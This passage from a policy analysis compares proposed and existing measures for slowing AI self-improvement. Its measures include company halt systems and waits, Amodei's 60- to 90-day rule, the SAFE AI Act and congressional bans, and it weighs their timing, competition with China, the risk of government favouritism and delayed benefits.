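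| Measure | What it measures | Who enforces it | How quickly it acts | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's halt system | Contact with the internet, or an order to stop | OpenAI | Within 35 seconds of an order | In use |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Progress on security and alignment | Anthropic | At once | Until January or later |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Days since training ended | Anthropic | With each new frontier model | Voluntary experiment |
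| 60- to 90-day wait | Days since a much more capable model appeared | A federal agency | With each such model, once a law is in force | Amodei's proposal |
| Chan and colleagues' priorities | AI's share of research and the pace of progress | Governments and outside auditors | When evidence triggers a prepared plan | Advice |
| SAFE AI Act | Growth in capabilities or inputs, and human oversight | CAISI and the commerce secretary | Emergency halts almost at once, most rules after 18 months | Discussion draft |
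| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence and its "precursor" traits | Probably the new department | Before superintelligence exists, if passed in time | Introduced, not law |
| Casar's narrower ban | Whether AI is building better AI | Depends on the final text | Depends on the final text | Priority for the next Congress |

### An 18-month start

Most of the SAFE AI Act's rules would take effect 18 months after the bill becomes law. In Chan and colleagues' worked example, progress takes about as long, 17 months, to reach ten times today's pace, but that period starts when AI takes over all of AI R&D.

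If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, which would be quick, most of its rules would start in September 2028. If full automation arrived in September 2027, the loop would already have been running for a year by then. In the worked example, progress would be about 2.7 times as fast as today and would reach the tenfold pace five months later. If full automation arrived in mid-2028, the rules would start about three months after it, when progress would be about 1.2 times as fast as today. If it arrived in 2030, the rules would already have been in force for more than a year.

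The commerce secretary would get the power to issue emergency halts almost immediately, which partly covers the gap. But to use that power well, the secretary would need to know what was happening inside the companies. If the embedded evaluators were among the measures that take 18 months, the secretary would depend on whatever the companies chose to disclose.

### Rivals who keep going

A company that slows down alone may only change who builds the most powerful AI first. Constantin reports that, the day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's own effort to stay ahead encourages others to race.

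A federal law would solve this problem among US companies but not with China. Amodei writes that US companies' models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Delaying full automation by two months would use up a sixth to a third of such a lead. Mowshowitz agrees with him that the US has room to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China, such as chip export controls.

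Lifland doubts the lead is anywhere near long enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an agreement with China. He would pause AI R&D as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the US was serious, then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as the US could without losing. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely.

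They disagree mostly about how long safety research needs. A slowdown within the US might be enough if it needs a year, but if it needs ten, even the 90-day wait would contribute very little without other countries. Neither side has shown how long it will take, which is a good reason to develop ways of verifying an agreement now.

### Who could misuse a power to halt

Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed law restricting AI research could let a government slow every company except one it favours. Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, but only through a defined administrative process that prevents secret or arbitrary decisions.

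Lifland supports the power too, though he thinks disputed judgments are unavoidable because the science of assessing AI risk is immature. He would still rather trust the government than leave companies to weigh the public's safety against their own interests. Rules such as a 90-day wait or a compute cap leave less room for favouritism, since every company can count the days or the chips. If an agency could extend the wait for one company but not another, favouritism would again be possible.

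### Delayed benefits and ordinary AI

Slower progress would also delay medical cures and other benefits, which is why Bostrom would keep any pause brief. This is a strong objection to a long halt to all AI work, but a weaker one to limits on self-improvement, because people could keep using existing models. Under IFP's approach and the AI Futures Project's inference rule, more compute would go to those uses. A pause could therefore bring some benefits of current AI sooner while delaying those that need a better model.

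Broad bans may also prohibit software that nobody considers dangerous. Reason's article argues that Sanders's bill would criminalise today's AI. Casar's narrower ban would avoid some of that but would need to define self-improvement carefully. For years, AI companies have used models to make calculations on their chips more efficient and to write code for filtering data. A ban on all use of AI to improve AI would make this routine work illegal.

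Amodei therefore wants to draw the line somewhere between such routine work and an AI that builds its successor without human involvement or understanding. But a law that banned only the extreme case would be easy to satisfy. If people still did 5% of the work and AI did the rest almost instantly, research could run up to twenty times as fast, as long as experiments kept pace.
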